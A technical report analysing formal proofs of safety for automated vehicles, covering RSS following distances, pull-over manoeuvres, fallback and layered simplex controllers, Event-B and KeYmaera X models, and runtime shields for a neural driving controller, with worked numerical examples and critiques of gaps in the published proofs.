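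The team also applied the method to a road with three driving lanes, a hard shoulder and two possible stopping places. The ego vehicle prefers the nearer place, but a parked vehicle may occupy it. The ego vehicle can't detect this until the place is within its sensing range, which is at least 50 m, so it must remain able to use either place until then. The other moving vehicles again keep a constant speed.

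### Where the constant-speed assumption enters

A complete merge shows which step needs the assumption. The ego vehicle is at position 0, travelling at 14 m/s. The follower is 10 m ahead of it in lane 2, the leader is at 75 m, and the car ahead in lane 1 is at 90 m. All three travel at 10 m/s, and the mark is at 160 m. The ego vehicle plans to overtake the follower and merge in front of it:

1. At the end of the preparation, the ego vehicle should be travelling at 10 m/s, like the leader. At this speed, the safe following distance is 14.8 m, both behind the leader and in front of the follower.
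2. The ego vehicle must therefore gain 24.8 m on the follower, which is the 10 m by which it trails and the 14.8 m by which it should lead.
3. It does this by accelerating for 3.0 s to 17 m/s and then braking for 2.4 s to 10 m/s. The preparation takes 5.4 s and covers 78.7 m.
4. In 5.4 s, each of the other vehicles travels 53.9 m. The follower is then at 63.9 m and the leader at 128.9 m, so the ego vehicle is 14.8 m in front of the follower and 50.2 m behind the leader.
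5. The mark is still 81.3 m away, and the lane changes and the stop need 47 m.

The gap to the car ahead is also large enough. The margin is smallest when the ego vehicle reaches 17 m/s. At that point, the gap is 73 m and the safe following distance is 50 m.

The proof assumes constant speed in step 4, which predicts where two other drivers will be in 5.4 s by adding speed times time to their present positions. This simple formula let the team turn a requirement about a future gap into an inequality about present positions and speeds. Unlike the safe following distance, the prediction does not account for braking. The other steps either concern the ego vehicle's own motion, which its controller decides, or use the speeds that step 4 takes as fixed.

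The two lane changes also use the constant-speed assumption. The gap to the leader cannot shrink while the ego vehicle cruises or brakes, but only because the leader never slows down.

### What happens if the leader brakes

If the leader starts to brake when the ego vehicle starts its preparation, the gap at the end is smaller than the proof predicts. The safe gap also grows, because a slower leader needs less road to stop.

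| What the leader does | Gap to the leader after 5.4 s | Safe gap at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| Holds 10 m/s | 50.2 m | 14.8 m |
| Brakes at 1 m/s² | 35.7 m | 19.7 m |
| Brakes at 3 m/s² to a standstill | 12.9 m | 21.1 m |
| Brakes at 8 m/s² to a standstill | 2.5 m | 21.1 m |

Braking at 3 m/s², about as hard as the ego vehicle's own comfortable braking, is already enough to make the merge unsafe.

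With braking at 1 m/s², the gap is long enough, but the plan still fails because the next stage requires the ego vehicle to be no faster than the leader. The ego vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s and the leader at 4.6 m/s. If the ego vehicle slowed to 4.6 m/s, the follower would need to be 19.7 m behind it, but it is only 14.8 m behind.

The plan can also fail if the follower changes speed. If the follower accelerates at 1 m/s² throughout the preparation, it gains 14.5 m, and the ego vehicle ends up 0.3 m in front of it instead of 14.8 m.

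In all these cases the ego vehicle is still in lane 1, at a safe distance from the car ahead, so it does not have to merge. It may then fail to reach the stopping place. It also can no longer merge behind the follower if the follower holds 10 m/s, because the listed manoeuvres never slow the ego vehicle below 10 m/s before it merges.

The danger is greater if the leader brakes after the merge. Suppose the ego vehicle is in lane 2 at 10 m/s, 14.8 m behind the leader, and the leader makes an emergency stop. The gap is long enough if the ego vehicle brakes within 0.3 s, but the proved program does not make it do so. Because the proof assumes that the leader never slows down, the program lets the vehicle cruise until it must brake for the mark. A vehicle that followed only the program would hit the leader after about 2.1 s.

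The team argues that another vehicle's change of speed can prevent the automated vehicle from reaching its goal but does not put it at risk of a collision, because the rule keeps a safe following distance from every vehicle ahead. The example shows that this is true only if something else monitors the distance and brakes when necessary. The team expected real vehicles to have such a layer, and Eberhart and colleagues later proved a design that includes one. The 2022 theorem covers only drives in which no other vehicle changes speed. If the follower brakes even slightly, the theorem no longer guarantees either the stop at the mark or the absence of collisions.

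### Intersections, where the other car may change speed

Haydon, Bondu and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the pull-over proof, did not assume constant speed in *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023). They studied an ego vehicle that turns right across the path of an oncoming car, again with traffic on the left. The collision zone is the area where the two paths cross. They asked when braking as hard as possible is a safe response for the ego vehicle.

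The oncoming car may accelerate up to a limit, cruise or brake. The proof uses two extreme versions of it, one that always accelerates as hard as possible and one that always brakes as hard as possible. The real car is always between these two. The proof treats the collision zone as occupied from when the accelerating version could arrive until the braking version has left.

The proof still assumes that both cars stay in their lanes, that cross traffic obeys its red light, and that the oncoming car starts braking within a response time once the ego vehicle is in the collision zone.

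The following calculation shows how much the freedom to accelerate matters. It uses the limits from the researchers' simulations: acceleration of up to 2 m/s², braking at 5 m/s² and a response time of 0.3 s. The ego vehicle is 5 m from the collision zone at 7 m/s, and the oncoming car is 30 m from it at 12 m/s. When the ego vehicle brakes, it enters the zone after 0.8 s and stops 2 m inside. The oncoming car starts braking 0.3 s after that:

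- If it has held 12 m/s until then, it needs 27.7 m in all and stops 2.3 m short of the zone.
- If it has been accelerating, it needs 34.7 m and drives into the zone where the ego vehicle is standing.

Braking would therefore look safe here if other road users were assumed to keep constant speed. The condition that Haydon and colleagues derive must hold for every permitted speed change, so it excludes this starting state. The ego vehicle would need a different response, such as accelerating to clear the zone.

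Two cars can interact in many ways, depending on which car reaches the zone first and which has started braking. The researchers described each car's position, speed and response timer separately, and a program combined the descriptions and worked backwards through them to find the condition. This took a couple of minutes, with some simple hints from the researchers. In Haydon and colleagues' simulations, no run that started with the condition true ended in a collision.

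This proof guarantees less than the pull-over proof because it sets no goal for the ego vehicle to reach. It shows only that the two cars are never in the collision zone together, not that the ego vehicle completes its turn.

The same treatment of other drivers would not be enough for the pull-over case, because a lane change needs a predictable gap several seconds ahead. In the merge above, suppose the leader and follower could each accelerate at up to 2 m/s² or brake at up to 5 m/s². After 5.4 s, the leader could be as far back as 85 m and the follower as far forward as 93 m. These ranges overlap, so the ego vehicle could not count on a gap between them.

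## A proof with a fallback controller for when others change speed

The pull-over program of 2022 needs a second controller that brakes when another vehicle changes speed. In 2023, Eberhart and colleagues added one and proved what the two controllers guarantee together. While the other vehicles hold their speed, the ego vehicle stops at the mark as before. When one of them speeds up or slows down, the ego vehicle no longer aims for the mark and follows the braking rule of the original RSS. The team calls this graceful degradation, meaning that the vehicle falls back to a weaker guarantee that rests on weaker assumptions.

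### Separating the assumption from the guarantee

The 2022 logic put the ego vehicle's duty to keep its distance and the assumption that others hold their speed in the same part of each statement. This caused no problem while the theorem covered only drives in which both were true. A proof about what happens after the assumption fails has to separate them, so the team moved to the five-part statement *A* : [*P*] α [*Q*] : *G*, where *A* is the assumption and *G* is the guarantee.

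The printed definition requires the goal *Q* to be true at the end of every run that finishes, even if *A* failed during the run. Taken literally, this would make the team's theorems false, because a vehicle that has stopped early is not at its target. The goal must therefore depend on *A* too.

The logic must also allow for drivers who act on their own, so it sorts quantities into three kinds. The controller's own data, such as the chosen acceleration, can jump. Positions and speeds change continuously. Environment variables, such as another car's acceleration, can change at any moment, and the program cannot influence them. A statement is correct only if it holds however the environment variables change. The quantity that a stretch of motion preserves may not contain an environment variable, so a proof can use limits on the front car's acceleration but cannot rely on its current value.

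### Running a program as long as a condition holds

The new building block is α ↓ *C*, read as "α as long as *C*". It runs α and stops it as soon as *C* becomes false, even halfway through a manoeuvre. An ordinary loop checks its condition only between complete runs of α, which would be too late for manoeuvres that last several seconds.

The construct is shorthand for a program that the older language could express. "Cruise while the target is ahead" becomes "cruise while the target is ahead and *C* is true", and the program tests *C* again before each later step.

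The fallback `α →_C β` runs the preferred controller α as long as the switching condition *C* holds, and then runs the fallback controller β if *C* is false. A slightly longer version also runs β if α finishes without meeting a second condition.

### A strong rule and a weak rule

Two rules show what such a combination guarantees. In the formulas, ∧ means "and" and ⇒ means "implies".

The strong rule covers drives in which the preferred controller is never interrupted:

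```
If     A : [P] α [Q] : G ∧ C    and    A ∧ Q ⇒ G
then   A : [P] α →_C β [Q] : G
```

If α guarantees under the assumption *A* that the switching condition stays true, then β never starts, so the combination behaves exactly like α and reaches the same goal.

The weak rule covers drives in which the switch may happen. It has a weaker assumption *A′*, and the fallback has its own precondition *P′*, goal *Q′* and guarantee *G′*:

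```
If     A  : [P]  α [Q]  : G
and    A' : [P'] β [Q'] : G'
and    A' ∧ C ⇒ A,   E ⇒ P' ∧ G',   Q ⇒ Q',   Q' ⇒ G'
then   A' : [P] α →_C β [Q'] : G'
```

The weaker assumption *A′* and the switching condition *C* must together imply the stronger assumption *A* (*A′* ∧ *C* ⇒ *A*), so the proof of α applies until *C* fails.

The proof of α covers only the time before the switch, since *C* has just become false. The proof of β applies only if *P′* is true when β starts. Connecting the two proofs therefore requires a statement *E*, which the team calls an interruption-extension, that is still true at the switch and can be shown to imply *P′*.

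In the pull-over case, *E* is the condition that the ego vehicle still has a safe following distance. When the leader brakes, its acceleration jumps but its position and speed do not, so a gap that was safe just before is still safe at that instant. The rule would fail for a controller that reacted only after the gap was already too short, because β would then start from a state its proof does not cover.

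### One lane, with a target to reach

The team's simplest example has one car in front of the ego vehicle and a target point further along the road. The preferred controller α brakes gently to a set speed v_min, cruises to the target, and then stops. The fallback β brakes to a stop. The switching condition is that the front car drives faster than v_min.

Take v_min = 15 m/s and comfortable braking b_min = 4 m/s². The ego vehicle is cruising at 15 m/s, 300 m short of its target, when the front car slows to 15 m/s:

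1. The switching condition becomes false and β takes over.
2. The ego vehicle needs 15² / (2 × 4) = 28 m to stop, which takes 3.75 s.
3. It stands still 272 m short of the target, without having hit anything.

If the front car had stayed above 15 m/s, the ego vehicle would have cruised for another 20 s and stopped 28 m beyond the target, which the goal allows.

Once the fallback starts, the controller does not return to normal driving. If the front car slows to 14.9 m/s on a hill and speeds up again a second later, the ego vehicle still brakes to a standstill.

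Among the paper's formal assumptions, only those for this example explicitly limit another vehicle's braking. The front car must never reverse, and it must brake less hard than b_min, the ego vehicle's comfortable braking rate. This limit is much gentler than b_max, the emergency braking rate that the safe following distance allows for. *Formal Verification of Automated Driving* (Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues, 2023), a shorter introduction to the same work, gives b_max in its verbal description of the scene, but its formal statement also has b_min.

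The difference matters when, for example, the ego vehicle drives at 15 m/s, 1 m behind a front car at 25 m/s. With the limits from the earlier worked example (a response time of 0.5 s and b_max of 8 m/s²), the safe distance is only 0.7 m, because the front car is much faster. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s², it stops after 39 m. The ego vehicle cruises for 19 m before the front car's speed falls to 15 m/s, and then needs 28 m to stop, so it hits the front car. If the front car brakes no harder than b_min, there is no collision, because the ego vehicle brakes at least as hard as the front car once both are at 15 m/s.

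This problem arises because the switching condition tests the front car's speed but not the gap. The printed proof relies on the gap staying above the safe distance while the ego vehicle cruises, but the gap can fall below that distance even when the front car brakes gently. The conclusion that no collision happens still holds under the b_min limit, for the simpler reason just given. The pull-over design avoids the problem by testing the gap as well.

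### The two pull-over theorems

For the pull-over case, α is the goal-aware program from 2022 and β is the collision-avoiding braking rule. The switching condition has three parts, all of which must be true for α to continue:

- The ego vehicle has a safe following distance from every vehicle ahead in its lane.
- If it is about to change lanes, it also has a safe following distance in the lane it is about to enter.
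- All three other vehicles have zero acceleration.

The lane-change part is necessary because the ego vehicle changes lanes instantaneously in this model, so a gap that was safe at one instant could otherwise be unsafe at the next.

Eberhart and colleagues prove two theorems about the same program from the same starting states:

| | Constant-speed theorem | Changing-speed theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed of other vehicles | Legal speeds and zero acceleration | Legal speeds and the following-distance assumption |
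| Precondition | The goal-aware RSS condition | The goal-aware RSS condition |
| True at the end | The ego vehicle is stationary at the mark on the shoulder | Nothing in particular |
| True throughout | The gap ahead is greater than the safe distance | The gap ahead is at least the safe distance |

The constant-speed theorem follows from the strong rule. The changing-speed theorem follows from the weak rule, and its last row allows equality because the gap may be exactly the safe distance at the switch. Equality still excludes a crash because two cars could touch only if the safe distance were zero, and then the ego vehicle would be slower than the car ahead or both would be standing still.

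In the earlier merge example, the 2022 program cruised into a leader that made an emergency stop 14.8 m ahead. With the fallback, the leader's braking triggers the switch to the fallback controller, and the ego vehicle brakes at 2.94 m/s², stopping 4 m behind the leader.

Allowing for changes in speed means losing the guarantee that the ego vehicle reaches its goal. Under the changing-speed theorem, the vehicle may end up in lane 1, in lane 2 or across the line between them.

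### What the changing-speed theorem still assumes

**The following distance.** The paper describes this assumption as other vehicles not crashing into the ego vehicle from behind. The formula is much stricter. A vehicle behind in the same lane must always satisfy

y − y_i > d(v, v_i) + 2ℓ,

where y and v are the ego vehicle's position and speed, y_i and v_i are those of the vehicle behind, d is the safe following distance and ℓ is the length of a vehicle. The two vehicle lengths do not add a margin. The model measures from the ego vehicle's front bumper to the other vehicle's rear bumper, so the distance includes both vehicles. Between the bumpers, the gap must exceed the full safe distance at every moment.

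With the limits from the team's 2022 test cases, this distance is 14.8 m at 10 m/s and 96 m at 28 m/s. Driving 96 m at that speed takes about 3.4 seconds. A later section covers how closely people follow in recorded traffic.

Even a follower who obeys RSS can violate this assumption. RSS allows the gap to fall below the safe distance for a while, provided that the follower responds in time and brakes, but the formula does not. In the merge above, the follower is exactly 14.8 m behind when the ego vehicle starts to brake. After 0.3 s, the follower's permitted response time, the gap is 14.7 m, but the required gap has grown to 15.9 m because the ego vehicle has slowed. The theorem therefore stops applying almost as soon as the fallback starts, although a follower who then brakes comfortably will not collide. To satisfy the formula, the follower would have to start 16.0 m behind, or 19.4 m if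 the driver takes one second to react.

The proof seems to need only the weaker version of the assumption, the one stated in words. The proof's guarantee concerns vehicles ahead, and the assumption rules out a vehicle behind getting ahead in the same lane, which it could do only by driving through the ego vehicle.

The theorem assumes that all other vehicles stay between the legal minimum and maximum speeds, which are 10 and 28 m/s in the 2022 test cases. A lead vehicle travelling at 10 m/s therefore cannot slow down without violating this assumption. The theorem does not cover the emergency stop described above, although the arithmetic shows that the fallback controller handles it.

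The minimum speed also conflicts with the following-distance assumption. If the ego vehicle brakes to a standstill in lane 2, the follower must keep driving at 10 m/s or more and stay at least the safe distance behind. It can do both for only a few seconds, and after that the theorem guarantees nothing. A simple fix seems to be moving the speed limits into the switching condition, so that a leader who drops below 10 m/s triggers the fallback, as in the one-lane example.

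The theorem needs a limit on how hard the leader can brake, but its list of assumptions doesn't include one. Suppose the ego vehicle and the leader both drive at 28 m/s with a gap just over the safe 96 m. If the leader could lose speed at any rate, it could be at 10 m/s an instant later, when the safe distance is 138 m. The guarantee would then be false even though every listed assumption was true. The safe-distance formula defines b_max as the front car's hardest braking, and a reader has to add that limit to the list.

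The switching condition requires the ego vehicle to know the other vehicles' accelerations, and it triggers the fallback controller unless they are exactly zero. In practice the ego vehicle would estimate them from changes in measured speed, and the estimates would be noisy, late and almost never exactly zero. If applied literally, the condition would trigger the fallback at the start of nearly every drive.

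A real vehicle would need a tolerance for other vehicles' accelerations. If it ignored accelerations of up to 0.1 m/s², then after the 5.4 s that the merge takes to prepare, another vehicle could be 1.5 m from its predicted position and 0.5 m/s faster or slower than predicted, so the plan would need margins of that size. A tolerance would also suit the logic better, because the definition of "as long as" calls for conditions made of strict inequalities, and "equal to zero" is not a strict inequality.

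### Who answers for a collision from behind

A fallback that brakes can cause a harm that the theorem doesn't cover. The ego vehicle slows down in a driving lane, perhaps to a standstill, because of a small speed change that the driver behind may not have noticed. If that driver hits it, people may be hurt, but the theorem is still correct because it guarantees nothing once its assumption fails.

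Eberhart and colleagues reply briefly that the ego vehicle "is not responsible for such collisions anyway", relying on the RSS principle that nobody should hit the car in front. Hasuo thinks limiting responsibility this way matters commercially because carmakers currently face liabilities with no defined limits.

Reaction times make responsibility harder to assign. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) defines a car as responsible if it was in a dangerous position and broke the driving policy between the "blame time" and the collision. With reaction times, the two cars can have different blame times, and it is not obvious that every accident has one. The paper still states a theorem that a car following the policy is never held responsible.

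The reply settles who is liable, but it does not show that braking was the safest choice. The fallback reduces the danger by braking at a comfortable rate, which gives the driver behind time to react. In the merge above, a follower 14.8 m behind who reacts only after 2 s can still avoid a collision by braking at 4.2 m/s², well below the rate of an emergency stop. The goal-aware plan also reduces the danger by merging only where there is a safe gap behind.

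Neither feature helps once the ego vehicle has stopped in a motorway lane. Hasuo equates the RSS escape with what the industry calls a minimum risk manoeuvre, which brings a vehicle to the safest available stop. Stopping in lane 2 is unlikely to be the safest option, and the goal-aware rule was meant to get the vehicle to the shoulder. The later discussion of crash records covers how often automated vehicles are hit from behind.

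When a follower comes too close, even if that is the follower's responsibility, the theorem no longer guarantees safety with respect to the vehicles ahead, because the guarantee holds only while the whole assumption does. The one-lane theorem guarantees that the ego vehicle won't hit the front car and needs no assumption about traffic behind, so a separate theorem for the vehicles ahead should be possible.

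### Handing control back

With a plain fallback, the ego vehicle permanently gives up its stopping place if the leader brakes even briefly. The full simplex architecture also lets α resume when the situation allows it. The state at the moment of return must then satisfy α's precondition and the switching condition, just as the state at the moment of interruption must satisfy β's precondition.

The controllers could then alternate without end. Eberhart and colleagues deal with this in three ways:

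- **Margins** separate the point of leaving from the point of return. The goal-aware controller gives up control when the gap falls to the safe distance plus a small margin, and gets it back only when the gap exceeds the safe distance plus a larger one. With margins of 1 m and 3 m and a safe distance of 14.8 m, it would hand over at 15.8 m and resume above 17.8 m.
- **Counters** limit the number of returns. Each time β starts, the program adds one to a count. When the count passes a set number, β keeps control to the end.
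- **Timers** make β run for a minimum time before each return, and forbid any return after a set time. With a minimum of half a second and a limit of 60 s, α can resume at most 120 times.

The margins apply only to distances. The test for zero acceleration has no margin, so a leader who keeps adjusting the accelerator could still make the controllers alternate. Using either counters or timers stops this, and the team proves that the run then ends.

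Before the goal-aware controller resumes, all other vehicles must again have zero acceleration, and at least one of the listed ways to the mark, not necessarily the original one, must work from the present position. If the leader has braked long enough to close the gap in front of the follower, the ego vehicle can merge behind the follower instead. The team saw both outcomes in simulation.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that most monitors that filter a vehicle's commands check collisions, road boundaries or the next manoeuvre. Its framework instead tests whether a high-level command leaves the mission feasible, for example whether the vehicle can still pass its checkpoints within its remaining budget. The changing-speed theorem guarantees nothing about reaching the goal after a return of control, and the ego vehicle may never reach it if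 the other vehicles keep changing speed.

### Three controllers in layers

The team's final design, the layered simplex architecture, uses both the goal-aware controller and the braking rule as fallbacks. A capable controller whose safety has not been proved drives most of the time. The goal-aware controller takes over when the goal-aware RSS condition is about to fail, and the braking rule takes over if another vehicle then changes speed.

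The capable controller is a black box that could start a lane change at any moment. The proof assumes only that it never skips a lane. The outer switching condition therefore requires the goal-aware condition to hold, with a margin, at the vehicle's current position, and also to hold if the vehicle moved half a lane to either side.

This makes the design cautious. Suppose the ego vehicle is driving in lane 1 and a slower car is a few metres ahead in lane 2. Moving half a lane over would be unsafe, so the outer condition is false and the goal-aware controller takes over, even if no lane change was planned.

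Both pull-over theorems carry over to the three controllers, but only in a form the team calls partially correct, which does not guarantee that the run ends. The ego vehicle keeps a safe distance from vehicles ahead throughout, and if the run ends and the others have held their speed, the vehicle is at the mark. The proof does not rule out a drive in which the controllers keep switching and the vehicle never stops on the shoulder.

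This does not affect the safety guarantee, since that applies at every moment of the drive, but it is a real gap for a vehicle that has to pull over in an emergency. The counters and timers would be the natural way to close the gap, but Eberhart and colleagues prove them only for a pair of controllers and do not apply them to the layered design.

### The Event-B model: switching in cycles

These proofs assume instantaneous switching, but software reads its sensors and makes decisions in cycles. Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa (2024) modelled the pull-over manoeuvre in cycles in *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement*. Event-B is a method for specifying a system in steps, from a rough model to a detailed one. Engineers write conditions that must always be true and events that change the state, and the Rodin tool lists what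 they have to prove.

Kobayashi and colleagues use three levels:

1. The whole controller is one unit. In each cycle it moves the vehicle somehow, and must keep the goal-aware condition true.
2. The capable controller, the fallback and the decision module are separate, and the model contains the rule for switching between them.
3. The fallback has its actual manoeuvres, such as cruising for a calculated time and then braking.

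Each level after the first includes a proof that the more detailed model does only what the rougher one allows, so the proof of the fallback's manoeuvres can use the switching rule without revisiting it.

They found the switching rule while trying to complete the proof at the second level. The capable controller may keep control only if the goal-aware condition would still be true after two cycles of the hardest possible acceleration. Two cycles are needed because a decision to switch takes effect only at the next cycle, and the capable controller drives until then.

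For the final stop, looking ahead means switching to the fallback only slightly earlier. At 14 m/s, with the 2022 limits, the vehicle needs 33.3 m to stop. If a cycle lasts 0.1 s, the decision module must switch when 37.1 m remain, about 4 m earlier. The fallback returns control when the same two-cycle test succeeds again. The model has no separate margin for the return, so the controllers can alternate as often as every cycle.

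The Event-B model assumes that every other vehicle keeps a constant speed, and its lane-change proof relies on this, as the 2022 proof did. The model also leaves out sensor errors, though Kobayashi and colleagues suggest adding a safety margin for them. They modeled the final stop and the change onto the shoulder in detail, and described how to extend the models to the earlier stages. They had to guide every proof by hand because Rodin's automatic provers are weak on real numbers.

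Eberhart and colleagues allow other vehicles to change speed but assume that the switch takes no time, while Kobayashi and colleagues allow for the delay but assume constant speeds. A vehicle on the road faces both changing speeds and a switching delay. The response time in the RSS formula could cover the delay if the switch is fast enough.

*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) studies vehicles that run some of their driving software on a remote computer and switch to their own computer when RSS detects danger. Across three scenarios, with ten switches in each, a direct switch took 96 ms on average. This delay comes before any braking and is almost a third of the 0.3 s response time in the pull-over test cases. The researchers shortened it by adding a "guarded" state, in which the vehicle's own planner already runs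 at a low rate before the danger arises.

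## Machine-checked and on-board proofs that let others accelerate and brake

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) allows for both changing speeds and a delayed reaction, whereas the pull-over proofs allow for only one or the other, but it covers only two cars in a single lane. The other car may choose any acceleration within its limits at any moment, and the ego vehicle may take up to T seconds to react.

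The model is written in differential dynamic logic, which combines programs with equations of motion much as dFHL does, and KeYmaera X checked every step of the proof. People still had to find the conditions for safe driving and the statements that stay true throughout the motion. Given these, the computer checked the whole proof in about three minutes.

### When the other car is in front

The model repeats a short loop:

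1. The other car chooses any acceleration between its hardest braking and its hardest acceleration.
2. The ego vehicle's controller runs. The model may skip this step if the controller last ran less than T seconds ago.
3. Both cars move for some time, at most until the controller is due again.

Because the second step is optional in the model, the other car can speed up and brake many times before the ego vehicle reacts. The theorem covers any number of passes through the loop, so it holds for a drive of any length. It assumes that both cars stay in one straight lane, never reverse and never exceed a top speed V. It also assumes that the other car never brakes harder than b_max and that the ego vehicle can always brake at b_min or harder. At the start, braking at b_min must be enough to prevent a collision.

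In each cycle, a controller, which may be a black box, proposes an acceleration. The proposal passes if the ego vehicle could follow it for T seconds, then brake at b_min, and still stop behind the front car, even if that car began an emergency stop now. Otherwise, the fallback overrides the proposal and brakes at b_min or harder.

For a proposed acceleration a and a speed v that does not drop to zero within T seconds, the required gap is the difference between the two cars' stopping distances plus

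(1 + a/b_min) · (v T + ½ a T²).

This is the RSS safe following distance in another form, with T as the response time and a in place of a_max. The required gap therefore depends on the acceleration the controller is about to choose. The table below gives this report's own calculations for the earlier worked example, in which both cars drive at 20 m/s, T is 0.5 s, b_min is 4 m/s² and b_max is 8 m/s².

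| Proposed acceleration | The gap must exceed |
|---|---|
| Speed up at 2 m/s² | 40.4 m |
| Hold the speed | 35.0 m |
| Brake at 2 m/s² | 29.9 m |
| Brake at 4 m/s² | 25.0 m |

Under the original RSS rule, the ego vehicle must start braking at b_min within the response time once the gap falls to 40.4 m. With this controller, it may hold its speed at a gap of 36 m and brake gently at 30 m. The controller keeps the approved acceleration until it runs again, so the proof covers the shorter gap without the extra software that Hassanin and colleagues' formula needs. The theorem does not require the car to reach a goal, so a car that brakes to a standstill and stays there satisfies it.

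### When the other car is behind

RSS gives the ego vehicle no duty towards a car behind it in the same lane, and the pull-over proof with a fallback assumes that this car keeps its distance. Prebet and colleagues instead let the ego vehicle respond to that car by accelerating.

To find the condition, they look at the road from the viewpoint of an observer who drives along at the top speed V. To this observer every slower car rolls backwards, and a car "stops" when it reaches V. A rear car that reaches V quickly is then as dangerous as a front car that stops quickly, and the same proof works with acceleration in place of braking. At the start, the gap must exceed

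(V − v_e)² / (2 a_min) − (V − v_o)² / (2 a_max),

where v_e and v_o are the speeds of the ego vehicle and the other car. Here a_min is the acceleration that the ego vehicle can always deliver, and a_max is the hardest acceleration of the car behind.

Suppose the top speed is 30 m/s. The ego vehicle drives at 20 m/s and can accelerate at 2 m/s², and the car behind drives at 25 m/s and can accelerate at 3 m/s². By an original calculation, the ego vehicle needs a lead of 20.8 m. If both accelerate as hard as they can, the lead shrinks to zero just as the ego vehicle reaches 30 m/s, and both cars then travel at the same speed.

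The driver behind may accelerate without ever braking, which is a much weaker assumption than the following-distance one. But the theorem also assumes that this driver never exceeds V and that the road ahead of the ego vehicle is free. The theorems for a car in front and a car behind each involve only one other car, and their requirements can conflict. If the ego vehicle in this example is also 25 m behind a car travelling at 20 m/s, it has to brake at 4 m/s² for the car in front and accelerate at 2 m/s² for the car behind. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues avoided this conflict by never requiring a car to speed up.

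### A neural network under supervision

The tool ModelPlex turns the proved model into a formula that software can evaluate in every cycle. The formula takes the measured positions and speeds and the proposed action, and is true only if the model permits that action. Prebet and colleagues applied it to a neural network that chooses between braking, holding speed and accelerating. The network had learned to drive in a simulator, highway-env, through reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by collecting rewards. The simulator's other cars use a standard formula for how human drivers follow the car ahead, and rarely make emergency stops.

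The researchers then made the front car brake hard, always starting from a gap that left enough room to stop. The network alone crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs. It never crashed when combined with either a monitor, which replaces an unsafe choice with the fallback, or a shield, which takes the network's highest-ranked choice among those that pass the formula.

They also used a verification program to search for inputs that lead the network to unsafe choices, and it found 14,917 regions of such inputs. Simulations of ordinary traffic that started in these regions produced 538 crashes, all of which braking would have prevented. They trained a second network in traffic with frequent emergency stops, and it did not crash in 1,000 test runs with a hard-braking front car. The search still found 11,059 unsafe regions for this network, and simulations of ordinary traffic that started there produced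 4,852 crashes.

The experiments also showed that a simulated car can easily behave differently from the car a proof assumes. In highway-env's standard configuration, the "brake" command only lowers a target speed by one step. A car that drives at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s and then "brakes" gets a target of 15 m/s, so it accelerates. No proof that relies on braking as its fallback applies to such a car, so the researchers had to train their networks to control acceleration directly. Later, in 221 simulated cases, the ego vehicle crashed despite making an emergency stop, an outcome the theorem rules out. These crashes came from the simulator's coarse time steps and disappeared with finer ones.

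In its original design, the shield intervenes only while the surroundings behave as the model assumes. In highway-env, this would have turned it off in most situations, so the researchers relaxed the test to check only whether the ego vehicle still had room to stop. Designers of vehicles for real roads also need to decide what the safeguard does when other drivers violate the model's assumptions.

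### What proof checkers found in RSS

*Slow Down, Move Over* covers RSS for two cars in one lane, driving either in the same direction or towards each other. Its theorem explicitly assumes that b_min is smaller than b_max. The paper also proves that the safe following distance is as small as possible, because from any shorter gap some sequence of permitted moves ends in a collision. In the worked example, a gap of 40.3 m is therefore too short, and only a change in the assumptions can reduce the required distance. It leaves the sideways rules for later work because a car can reverse its sideways motion without stopping first.

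According to the paper's text, the front car may brake up to its limit while the rear car carries out the proper response. But the printed formula for the front car lacks a minus sign, so taken literally, this car would have to speed up. The printed runtime monitor has the same error. A reader has to open the proof file to find out which version KeYmaera X checked.

Crisafulli, Taha and Wolff (2021), in *Modelling and Proving Safety in Autonomous Cars Scenarios in HOL-CSP*, used Isabelle, another proof checker, and found cases that the 2017 hand proof does not cover. The hand proof compares the order of the two cars at the start and end of a response time and assumes they do not collide in between. In an example made up for this report, the rear car is 4 m behind the front car, driving at 20 m/s and braking at 8 m/s², while the front car drives at 10 m/s and accelerates at 2 m/s². The calculated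 gap is −1 m after one second, so the cars have collided, but it is 4 m again after two seconds, so comparing only the start and end would miss the collision.

The researchers repaired the argument by dividing the response time into much shorter steps. They proved that no collision happens in a lane where every car follows RSS, so the rule itself is still valid. The work took about three months of one person's time. The researchers remain sceptical of some wider claims for RSS, such as that it also handles curved roads and obstacles.

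The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to keep a safe distance but does not define how long it is. Rizaldi and Immler, in *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*, supply a definition in Isabelle. They assume that both vehicles brake at constant rates and never reverse, and they distinguish three situations:

- If the rear car would stop before reaching the front car's present position, the distance is safe.
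- If the rear car would stop at or beyond the point where the front car stops, the cars collide.
- Otherwise the program solves a quadratic equation to see whether the cars meet while both are still moving.

The last situation includes the case Koopman and colleagues found missing from the RSS formula, in which the rear car has the better brakes. The resulting program checks whether a vehicle obeys the rule but does not drive, so it has no fallback.

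### Robots that promise to be at rest

All these proofs need a limit on how hard the front car can brake. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2017) does not assume one. In its basic model for wheeled robots, an obstacle can instantly switch to any direction and any speed up to a maximum V. A robot cannot escape from an obstacle that chases it, so the paper proves a weaker property than freedom from collisions.

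Passive safety means that if a collision happens, the robot is standing still at the time. The robot may choose a new path only if its distance to every obstacle exceeds

s²/(2b) + V s/b + (A/b + 1) · (½ A ε² + ε (s + V)),

where s is the robot's speed, b its braking, A its hardest acceleration and ε its longest reaction delay. The first term is the robot's stopping distance, and the second is how far an obstacle can travel towards it in the meantime. The last term allows for the delay. When no new path passes the test, the robot brakes along its present path, which it has already checked.

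Passive safety permits a robot to stop directly in front of something that cannot stop in time. Passive friendly safety rules this out by adding the obstacle's own stopping distance, V²/(2b_o) + τV, where b_o is how hard the obstacle can brake and τ is its reaction time. An extra part of the proof shows that an obstacle braking in a straight line can always avoid the stationary robot. A fourth definition, passive orientation safety, makes the robot responsible only for what its sensors can see, but also requires that it can stop before leaving the area it has seen.

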